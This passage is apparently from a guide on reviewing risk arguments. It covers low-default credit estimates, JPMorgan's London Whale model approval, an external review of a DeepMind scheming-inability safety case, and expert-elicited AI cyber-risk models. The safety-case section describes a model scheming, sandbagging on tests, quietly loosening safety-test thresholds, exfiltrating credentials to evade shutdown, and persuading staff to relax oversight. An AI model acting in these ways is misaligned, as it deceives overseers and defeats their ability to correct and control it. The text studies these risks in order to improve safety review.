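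The most pessimistic assumption about A that respects the ranking is that its borrowers are as risky as everyone else. All 800 can then count as evidence about A. If defaults are independent, the calculation behind the 3/n rule gives the upper bound at any confidence level γ:

p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/800)

At 95 percent confidence, this gives a bound of 0.37 percent. For grade B, the bank can use only the 700 borrowers in B and C, and the bound rises to 0.43 percent. No grade is riskier than C, so for C the bank can use only that grade's 300 borrowers, and the bound is 0.99 percent.

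The method is clearly better than entering zero, and a validator can check every step. It also makes the remaining judgments easy to see. One is the confidence level. With the same data, the bound for grade A is 0.09 percent at 50 percent confidence and 0.86 percent at 99.9 percent, almost ten times as high. Pluto and Tasche favored moderate levels, but thought the choice would take expert judgment and suggested that supervisors might set it. Another judgment is how strongly defaults are correlated. If borrowers tend to default together, a year without defaults may only mean that it was a good year. When Pluto and Tasche used the lowest correlation in the Basel formula for corporate loans, the bound for grade A at 95 percent confidence rose from 0.37 to 1.31 percent.

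The ranking is also an assumption, and the validator cannot test it directly on a portfolio without defaults. The validator has to ask why the bank thinks an A borrower is safer than a C borrower, and whether those reasons are sound.

Critics found the method too conservative, but *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reports that practitioners seemed to use it widely. The paper replaces the arbitrary confidence level with a Bayesian calculation, although someone still has to choose the prior belief from which the calculation starts. When defaults are only weakly correlated, the results resemble upper bounds at confidence levels between 50 and 75 percent.

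Pluto and Tasche did not think their bound would be much use for backtesting, because a bank's own estimates would normally be well below it and almost any plausible model would pass. The bound does give the bank a cautious number to use while it lacks data.

### The London Whale

In the best-documented failure of model review at a bank, the reviewers approved a model with little time or data. The bank could have backtested it fairly well with more of both.

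JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. One of them held such large positions that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale. In March 2013, a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the losses at $6.2 billion or more. JPMorgan's own task force had reported two months earlier.

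In January 2012 the office was over its value-at-risk limit, and a new model for calculating value at risk was already awaiting approval. The bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, its internal model reviewers approved the new model, which cut the office's calculated value at risk from $132 million to $66 million and brought the office back under its limit without it having sold anything.

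The reviewers noticed some of the problems, including that staff calculated value at risk by hand in spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". They made automation part of an action plan but approved the model anyway. The automation never happened, and the task force found that nobody had checked. The reviewers also accepted limited backtesting, because the office lacked the data for more, and did not analyze the results closely enough. The 2011 guidance on effective challenge, then less than a year old, called for banks in this position to pay more attention to a model's limitations, but JPMorgan used the model to decide how much risk its traders could take.

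The office had been pressing for quick approval. The task force found some evidence that this pressure led the reviewers to speed up, and thought it might have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

A few months later, the bank found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. The modeler had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate went from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The task force thought this had probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered the value at risk. Anyone who checked the formula could have found the mistake without knowing what the portfolio would later lose. But the task force could not establish when the mistake was made, so the reviewers may never have had a chance to see it.

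The bank also had a benchmark, a separate measure that estimated the portfolio's possible losses over a year at the 99.9 percent level, the same standard as for operational risk. According to the Senate subcommittee, it produced a figure of $6.3 billion in early 2012, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". The actual loss was close to that figure. Since a loss at the 99.9 percent level should happen only once in a thousand years, the benchmark may well have been too optimistic as well. But somebody should have investigated why two measures of the same portfolio differed so much.

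Influence was the condition for effective challenge that failed most plainly of the three. The reviewers identified a real weakness, but the bank used the model as though they had not. JPMorgan admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that escalation was poor in the first quarter and that scrutiny did not keep up with the portfolio, whose face value roughly tripled in those three months.

Incentives also failed, though mostly outside the review group. The model's developer worked for the people whose limit depended on his model, and some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. Competence was mixed. The reviewers knew enough to distrust the spreadsheets, but they misjudged how much the missing backtests mattered. The developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and the office's new chief risk officer was still learning the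 job while the traders built up the positions.

Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's account an inside job and pointed out that the task force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's view of himself. This is a good reason to doubt how the task force divided the blame among senior managers, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings about the model. Those findings embarrassed the bank, and the Senate subcommittee, which had no reason to protect Dimon, described the model's approval in much the same way.

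### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of these practices apply directly to AI. An AI company that wants to release a model has the same reason to hurry its reviewers as the traders had, and a conditional approval does little if nobody checks that the conditions are met. The sensitivity test used on the rogue-trading workshop would also work on a safety case. If the conclusion changes when an expert's estimate is replaced with one she could not rule out, the reviewer has found a weakness, whatever happens later.

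Banks' experience with operational risk also suggests asking less of reviewers. A bank needed a number from its model, and the validators could not narrow that number down. A company deciding whether to release an AI model can ask more specific questions that reviewers have a better chance of answering, such as whether a particular test supports a particular claim.

In other ways the banks had an easier task. They had data on thousands of small losses and some very large ones at other banks, so their experts were extrapolating from events of a known kind. Reviewers of AI models have near misses, but no record of catastrophes at other companies. The method of Pluto and Tasche shows the effect of lacking such outside evidence. Grade A gets a low bound because the calculation includes evidence from riskier grades. The clean record of an AI model already in wide use might similarly count as evidence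 for a clearly less capable one, if their safeguards and users were comparable. The most capable new model is like grade C, because there is no riskier system whose record could be included, and its own record has only just begun.

Banks also held capital to absorb losses that their models missed, and JPMorgan survived losing $6 billion. Regulators who distrusted a model could demand more capital or replace the model with a crude formula, and the bank could carry on. Capital cannot undo an AI catastrophe, so a company that distrusts its safety case has to limit what the model can do, limit who can use it, or delay the release.

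JPMorgan also learned how badly its reviewers had done, because the portfolio lost billions within months and two investigations followed. If the market had moved the other way, the same hurried approval would probably have seemed adequate. A poor review of an AI safety case could seem adequate for years.

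## How a reviewer tests the assumptions, evidence and logic of a safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a critique of a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes each step the reviewers took, which makes it an unusually clear account of how such a review works.

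The safety case dates from 2025 and covers the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is an inability case, so the company argues that the model could not cause severe harm this way even if it tried. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with such unintended goals) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing about itself and its surroundings and being able to use that knowledge.
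2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The company supports the first part with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests.

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing each other. Their pooled notes already contained many of the problems they later documented, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more. The structured steps that followed may therefore have helped them more with pinpointing where their doubts applied and arguing for them than with finding new ones.

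### Fixing the claim, the system and the decision

Reviewers first have to know exactly what the developer is claiming. Google DeepMind's top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this includes harm from accidents and misuse, although most of the paper is about scheming. The abstract is more cautious, calling the model "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that the company chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommended that the company either narrow the claim or argue for the rest of it.

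The safety case does not define severe harm. In other work, the company had described it as harm to humanity as a whole and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they looked at a New York law and a British government scale and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also had to work out which system the claim was about. The company had mainly tested the language model on its own. In use, the system also includes software that assembles the model's prompts and lets it act in several steps, as well as memory, tools, monitors and people who approve its work. The reviewers divided the whole system into 11 components, and the company's tests covered one of them. The reviewers also could not tell how widely the company would use the system. "Internal deployment" might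 mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search and Android.

Finally, the reviewers asked what decision the case supported. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on it to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had published it as research. They chose to judge it by the standard for a deployment decision, which explains some of their harsher findings. For example, they fault the company for not publishing a hazard log. That omission is normal in a research paper but serious in a document that justifies a release.

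### Mapping the routes to harm

A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers tends to check only those. The team therefore made its own list of ways an internally deployed model could lead to severe harm and compared it with the developer's.

Some of these routes are indirect. A misaligned model that helps write the company's safety tests might slightly loosen a scoring threshold, and months later a more capable successor might pass a test it should have failed. The reviewers thought the first model would probably need situational awareness to do this deliberately but would not need much stealth, because people cannot closely check so much AI-written code. They rated this route's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising.

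Other routes start with an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests a model in a supposedly isolated environment but gives it a privileged account and an open internet connection. The model collects passwords and other credentials, sends some outside, and sets itself up where the company cannot easily shut it down. The model would need hacking skill and the ability to plan far ahead. Stealth and situational awareness would help, but the reviewers did not think they were necessary.

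These scenarios are a problem for the claim that the model could not cause severe harm. They are less of a problem for the narrower claim that it could not do so by scheming, because a model that exploits a careless setup without hiding anything is not scheming. Some of the reviewers' most striking scenarios therefore count against the safety case only because the company worded its claim broadly. The plausibility ratings are also judgments, made with no more outcome data than the company had.

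### Finding the assumptions

Claims-argument-evidence (CAE) notation, a common way to lay out a safety case, presents it as a tree. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims that support it are below, and evidence is at the bottom. An argument between each claim and its support explains why the claim follows from that support.

The reviewers used a stricter version, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed in *Assurance 2.0*. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' paper demonstrates the method but doesn't test it independently. Under Assurance 2.0, authors should make each step deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if everything below it is true. This usually means adding a side claim, which states an assumption that would otherwise go unmentioned.

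*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The company supports this with claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down in an emergency. Even if all three are true, the company could miss the deadline by hesitating between steps. The argument therefore needs a side claim that each step follows the last without delay. Once that assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask whether staff would act that quickly under pressure.

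Google DeepMind's safety case had no such side claims, so the reviewers had to work out the assumptions themselves. The most important concern stealth. The company reasoned that oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same level of skill. This assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that the company oversees AI at least as closely as it oversees people, and that AI is similar enough to people for the comparison to hold. The company's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

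The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the idea that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that they put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the ordinary controls failed without anyone having to hide anything.

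The CrowdStrike example is a valid counterexample to the company's premise as written. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both were also accidents, whereas a saboteur must make the harmful change look innocent, which takes some stealth. But if honest mistakes can get through review and do this much damage, sabotage may not need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The examples don't establish how much stealth a scheming model would need, only that the company had not justified assuming that a model would need so much.

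The reviewers also read the sources the company cited. The company had claimed an expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, and cited two works as evidence. One supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but gives no minimum level. The other also discusses ways a misaligned model could go wrong without any awareness.

### Checking each inference

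Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, examined every step, and then criticized each other's work. Their main logical objection was to how the two branches fit together.

If a scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness, the company only has to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of them. But the reviewers thought that either ability could be enough on its own, so they advised the company to argue that the model lacks both. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth might openly persuade employees to relax their oversight.

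The company could reply that any model that uses information about its situation has situational awareness, wherever the information came from. But it had not defined basic situational awareness precisely enough to settle this. The second example is harder to answer, because persuasion can work even when the people it targets can see it happening.

### What a failed test is worth

The second part of Google DeepMind's argument relies on tests that the model mostly failed. To judge how strong this evidence is, a reviewer needs to know how likely the same result would be if the model had the ability being tested.

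Let C be the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and E the evidence that it failed a test for that ability. The weight of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on C after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 is therefore useful evidence, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. I. J. Good used the logarithm of the ratio, which lets a reviewer combine independent pieces of evidence by adding their logarithms.

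Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the idea with a program that decides whether a system has passed its tests. Its developers have checked the program thoroughly, but only on an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the developers would have seen the same good results whether or not the program handles the new requirements correctly. The results are therefore no evidence that it does, and the ratio is 1.

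Deliberate underperformance on a test, known as sandbagging, can bring the ratio close to 1 as well. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails the test 99 percent of the time, and a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that a model with the ability might fail on purpose. If the reviewer starts out thinking that C is as likely as not, a failed test has these effects:

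| Chance that a capable model fails on purpose | Chance that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio | Probability of C after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1 | 52% |

More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose a capable model has a 50 percent chance of hiding its ability, and a model that hides its ability fails every test. However many tests the company runs, the chance that a capable model fails them all never drops below 50 percent. The likelihood ratio therefore stays below 2, and the probability of C below 67 percent. The company would do better to find evidence that the model is trying. If that lowered the chance of deliberate failure from 50 percent to 5 percent, a single failed test would raise the probability of C to 87 percent.

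Google DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible. The reviewers objected that the company took no steps to rule it out and did not examine how its conclusion would change if sandbagging had occurred. They also saw a circularity, since a model aware enough to fail a test on purpose is the kind of model the tests are meant to catch. The reviewers had no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sandbagged, but they criticized the company for offering no proof that it hadn't, a standard that perhaps no inability case could meet. A reviewer could more fairly ask for a table like the one above, with an argument for which row applies.

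### Weighing the tests one by one

The reviewers used five categories for the company's tests, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing likelihood ratios. They thought any figures would be too subjective, and that the real disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right thing.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support for the company. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and then cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third test, a long exercise in strategic rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could fail it through poor planning as easily as through lack of stealth. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against the company. In one of these, the company's own results showed that models swayed people's decisions without detection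 between 35 and 56 percent of the time.

Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness had the same basic design, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that the 11 tests were worth about three independent ones. If each independent test doubled the odds that the claim was true, 11 would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only eight.

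For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate confirmation of the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the behavior the tests measure, but only weak confirmation of the claim the safety case relies on, that the model lacks the ability when deployed. For example, most of the situational awareness tests used a single session, so a model that gradually learned about its surroundings from stored notes or repeated work could have failed them all.

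The two reviewers who did this weighing said it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if there is time. The review's summary of findings still includes the verdict of weak confirmation, which a reader should probably treat as a considered opinion about the tests rather than a measurement.

### Recording the defeaters

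A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine part of a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and Google DeepMind's case has an example of each. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. The CrowdStrike outage counts against the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the evidence itself. Google DeepMind compared its model with people on some tests, but it tested very few people and got noisy results. An undercutting defeater is a doubt about whether the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. The tests may be accurate, but a model that fails them could still be stealthy once it has tools and memory.

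Reviewers attach each defeater to the claim or step it challenges. The developer can then show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system, or change the safety case. Until one of these happens, that part of the argument and everything above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported under Assurance 2.0, even if nobody has confirmed or refuted the defeater. This strict rule prevents a developer from treating a serious weakness as resolved just because the safety case lists it.

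Few developers could resolve every defeater at once, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that developers decide which to address first by considering how much each would damage the logic of the case and the confidence in it, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve.

The review's published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted, according to the reviewers' labels. The company had acknowledged, for example, that an AI might act too fast for people to keep up and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. The reviewers added that the argument was too narrow for the broad claim, that either ability might be enough on its own, and that the model had not been tested as part of a complete system. Four person-months of outside work therefore produced about ten new doubts, some of them serious. Nobody knows how many the reviewers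 missed. When they went back to their first notes at the end, they found several points they had not had time to develop, including the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between.

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is supposed to start an exchange with the developer. This review covered only one round, and the published paper contains no reply from Google DeepMind, so readers cannot tell which objections the company could have answered. The reviewers contrast their work with that of METR, a research organization that had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. They write that in a closer exchange they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

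### Building a counter-case

A list of doubts can leave readers unsure how much the doubts matter together. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that reviewers also have a counter-case built, ideally by a separate team, to argue against the safety case's main claim. A counter-case is easier to make than a safety case because one strong objection is enough.

The three counter-cases in the Google DeepMind review are more modest. The reviewers tried to show only that the company had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not that the model would cause it.

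In their first counter-case, the reviewers question the tests. They raise the doubts about sandbagging, overlap and narrow coverage, and add that testing alone cannot establish a chance of failure as low as one in a billion, a problem engineers met with aircraft software. They also point out that tests for stealth have a limited life, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them.

The second counter-case is about human oversight. The company never described in practical terms who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or who could shut the model down. AI can produce more output than people can read, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. Reviewers may also become tired or too trusting. A model may also help build the monitoring tools that later check its successors.

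In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that a developer needs more than product tests to justify deployment. It also needs to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, employs competent safety staff, and gives someone the authority to stop a release.

The second counter-case weakens the safety case most, because the company's argument that top human-level stealth would be needed depends on oversight it did not describe. The third is reasonable advice but less informative about this particular safety case. The reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, and an objection that applies to almost every AI company doesn't help a reader distinguish a good safety case from a bad one.

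The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter the developers' tendency to look for support for their own conclusions. It probably helps the reviewers find flaws, but it also makes false alarms more likely, and the review gives no way to estimate how many of its objections are false alarms.

### Stating the residual doubt

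Some doubts will survive any review. In Assurance 2.0, a finished case is "indefeasible", meaning that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. The case may still contain residual doubts, but the developer must have examined each one, assessed its risk, and consciously accepted that risk.

Google DeepMind listed its own doubts and said it expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it gave neither an estimate of the remaining risks nor a reason for accepting them. The company had limited its conclusion to the model's immediate successors within four months, but had named no event that would invalidate the conclusion sooner. The reviewers considered this important because developers are working on some of the abilities that the model lacks, according to the safety case. These include a better understanding of its situation, which would also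 make the model a more useful assistant.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues found a harder problem in their cyberattack example. A company cannot test its model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it might propose to watch for them after release. If a reviewer doubts that the monitoring would notice a new attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires the company to assess the risk from that doubt. But that means estimating the likelihood and severity of attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, with the company arguing that it could limit the damage from an unforeseen attack. This seems sensible for cyberattacks that cause financial losses, but it is less helpful for a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

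### The dispute over numerical confidence

A manager who has to approve a release may want a single number for how likely the safety case is to be right. The conclusion of a deductive argument is true whenever all its parts are, so a reviewer can multiply the probabilities of the parts if they are independent. A more cautious rule, which works whether or not the parts are independent, is to add up their probabilities of being wrong. If three parts each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 15 percent.

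Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both rules to the fragment of their example about taking a model offline within seven days. The fragment has seven parts that need probabilities. To be 95 percent confident in its conclusion, they would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in every part. A full safety case is much larger. If it had 50 independent parts at 99.3 percent each, confidence in its conclusion would fall to 70 percent.

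Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, raised a more basic objection in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Most of the inventors had supported their technique with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the example and altered it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for altering.

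One kind of counterexample showed that a formula could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety case covers 21 hazards and a formula averages the confidence that engineers have dealt with each one. If they have fully dealt with 20 and done nothing about the last, the average is still 95 percent. Another kind showed that the result could depend on how the engineers happened to divide up the hazards. If they split each of the 20 solved hazards in two, the average rises to 98 percent, although the system is as dangerous as before.

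Only two of the techniques had any data on whether they worked. In the better study, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. The formula's answers differed from the students' by roughly one point, about as much as the students' answers varied when they judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the same data to set the formula and to test it, and agreement with students does not show that the formula is correct. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

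Practitioners also seem to doubt numerical methods. In an interview study cited by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of them and only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby think their approach avoids these problems because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Multiplication does avoid the problem in the first illustration, since one hazard with zero confidence makes the whole product zero. It does not fully avoid the second, because an engineer who gives one hazard 99 percent might split it into five and give each part 99 percent, and the product would then be 95 percent. But Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures, and use them to compare versions of an argument or to see where more work would help most.

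*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026) presents a new method that accounts for how much claims depend on one another, and reports that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it. The paper still treats logic and challenge by critics as the main criteria. Avoiding known counterexamples is an improvement, but the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for would require controlled experiments or studies of past cases.

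The Google DeepMind reviewers did not calculate an overall confidence figure, because the argument still had unresolved defeaters. This was sensible, since a precise figure for an unsound argument would mislead. Even for a sound argument, the figure is only as reliable as the judgments used to calculate it. If experts cannot tell whether to assign 99.3 percent or 98 percent confidence to each of the seven parts of the cyberattack example, they cannot tell whether confidence in the conclusion should be 95 percent or 87 percent.

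## How a reviewer tests probabilities that came from experts

Some researchers want AI companies to put numbers on the risk from their models, as nuclear engineers do for reactors. Nobody has data on most of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, so the researchers ask experts for the probabilities. A reviewer can check how the researchers obtained these probabilities and how much the risk estimate would change under other reasonable choices.

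### How the models work

A quantitative risk model starts from one scenario, such as criminals using AI to break into a company. The researchers split it into steps and estimate the probability of each step, given that the attackers have got through the previous ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected harm per year is then:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

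In this area, much of the published work on AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the steps in each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another.

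For each scenario, they first estimated the risk without useful AI, mainly from past incidents and security companies' statistics. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). They used two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

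Each expert gave a best guess and a range, and the researchers fitted a curve to these answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every number in the model from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Many runs together produce a spread of possible losses. Because each run uses only one expert, the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about several steps are multiplied together. Mixing experts within a run would make the total look more certain than it is.

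*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this as one of two approaches that researchers are building on. The other is meant for setting risk thresholds and uses a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend on which others.

### How far apart the experts were

SaferAI's researchers had begun with a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group attacking a large company would be to develop and install working malware. They told the experts that the probability was 25 percent without AI, then showed them five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the probability assuming that it was the hardest one the group's AI could solve.

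The researchers invited 20 people. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts put the probability at 30 to 35 percent with the models of late 2024, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. On the fourth task, three experts in the first group started between 40 and 60 percent and, after a discussion, ended between 55 and 60. Two experts in the second group started at 32 and 35 percent and both ended at 33. Discussion brought each group's members closer together but widened the gap between the group averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The overall average was 48 percent, which none of the five had given.

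The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. The second group thought that real attacks are messier than competition puzzles. These reasons are more useful to a reviewer than the average estimate, because they show that the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures, which testing the AI on more puzzles would not settle.

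For the later study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Even one scenario was a lot of work, because it had ten numbers to estimate at five levels of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and a single cybersecurity expert checked its estimates for implausible values. They could compare the model with human experts only on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which is closer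 to the truth, but the difference is a reason to distrust the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which a reviewer also needs to see.

### Small changes in five steps

Suppose a model of a ransomware attack has five steps, and each step's probability assumes the attackers have completed the earlier steps. The middle column below gives the experts' average. In the other columns, every probability is 10 percentage points lower or higher.

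| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Gain administrator rights | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Reach the important machines | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Encrypt them before anyone notices | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Collect a ransom | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **All five** | **0.36%** | **1.44%** | **4.2%** |

The high total is almost 12 times the low one. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, the model predicts about four successful attacks with the low total and 42 with the high one. Few experts could justify choosing 40 percent over 50 percent for any of these steps, and the two groups in the pilot differed by 25 percentage points on one step.

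Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel, so this is close to a worst case for errors of that size. But experts who think AI is very helpful to attackers will probably give higher answers at every step, and then the errors do not cancel.

### What a reviewer can challenge

A reviewer can first look for routes to harm that the model leaves out. If the attackers in the example could fall back on bribing an employee, and this worked 2 percent of the time, their chance of success would rise from 1.4 to 3.4 percent. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past, and removed those they considered unrealistic. That is sensible for estimating ordinary crime, but it could exclude attacks that only become possible with AI. The total also leaves out the chance that the whole model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues would add as a separate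 term.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90 percent of the time, while the others succeed 10 percent of the time. The average attacker has a 50 percent chance at the first step. An expert who uses 50 percent for all five steps gets about 3 percent for the whole attack. The right answer is about 30 percent, because almost everyone who gets past the first two steps is skilled. The correct probabilities for the five steps, each assuming success at the earlier ones, are 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 percent.

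Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume the attackers had succeeded at the previous step. A reviewer should check the experts' written reasons to see whether they really imagined the attackers who would have got that far. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests modeling dependence with copulas, functions that describe how variables move together. Copulas help only if someone can say how strong the dependence is, which usually takes another expert judgment.

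Experts may also stay too close to a number they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the pilot, all seven experts knew the baseline of 25 percent, and their final answers for the easiest task were all between 25.5 and 30 percent. Those answers may be correct, since the task was easy. Some participants also said they felt a pull to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A reviewer could ask the researchers to repeat the exercise with the tasks in random order, or with a different baseline for half the experts, although a panel of nine is small to divide in two.

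The choice of experts is easier to test. The nine people in the ransomware study were a convenience sample, and the 34 who did not take part might have answered differently. The reviewer can recalculate the total with each expert left out in turn, although this won't show what the 34 would have said. In the pilot, leaving out the second group would raise the average for the fourth task from 48 to 58 percent.

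The result can also depend on how the experts' answers are averaged. The ordinary (arithmetic) average adds the answers and divides by their number, while the geometric average multiplies n answers and takes the nth root. For the five answers to the fourth task, the two rules give 48 and 46 percent, so the choice hardly matters. But for two answers of one in ten and one in 100,000, the arithmetic average is about 5 percent and the geometric average is about 0.1 percent. Neither rule is always right, but a reviewer can ask for both results and object if the conclusion holds under only one.

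Finally, the reviewer can look for the inputs that most affect the total. When the total is a simple product, doubling any one input doubles it. But a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, so raising one from 85 percent to certainty adds at most 18 percent to the total. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about probabilities that were already that high. The number of attackers and the damage per attack have no such limit, and the experts disagreed much more about them than about the probabilities. A reviewer with little time should start with those two quantities.

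### Asking experts in a better way

Both SaferAI studies followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the question alone. In the full version, she gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, her best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. Choosing the range before stating her confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then compare their answers and reasons in a moderated discussion, and each revises her own estimate. They do not have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically.

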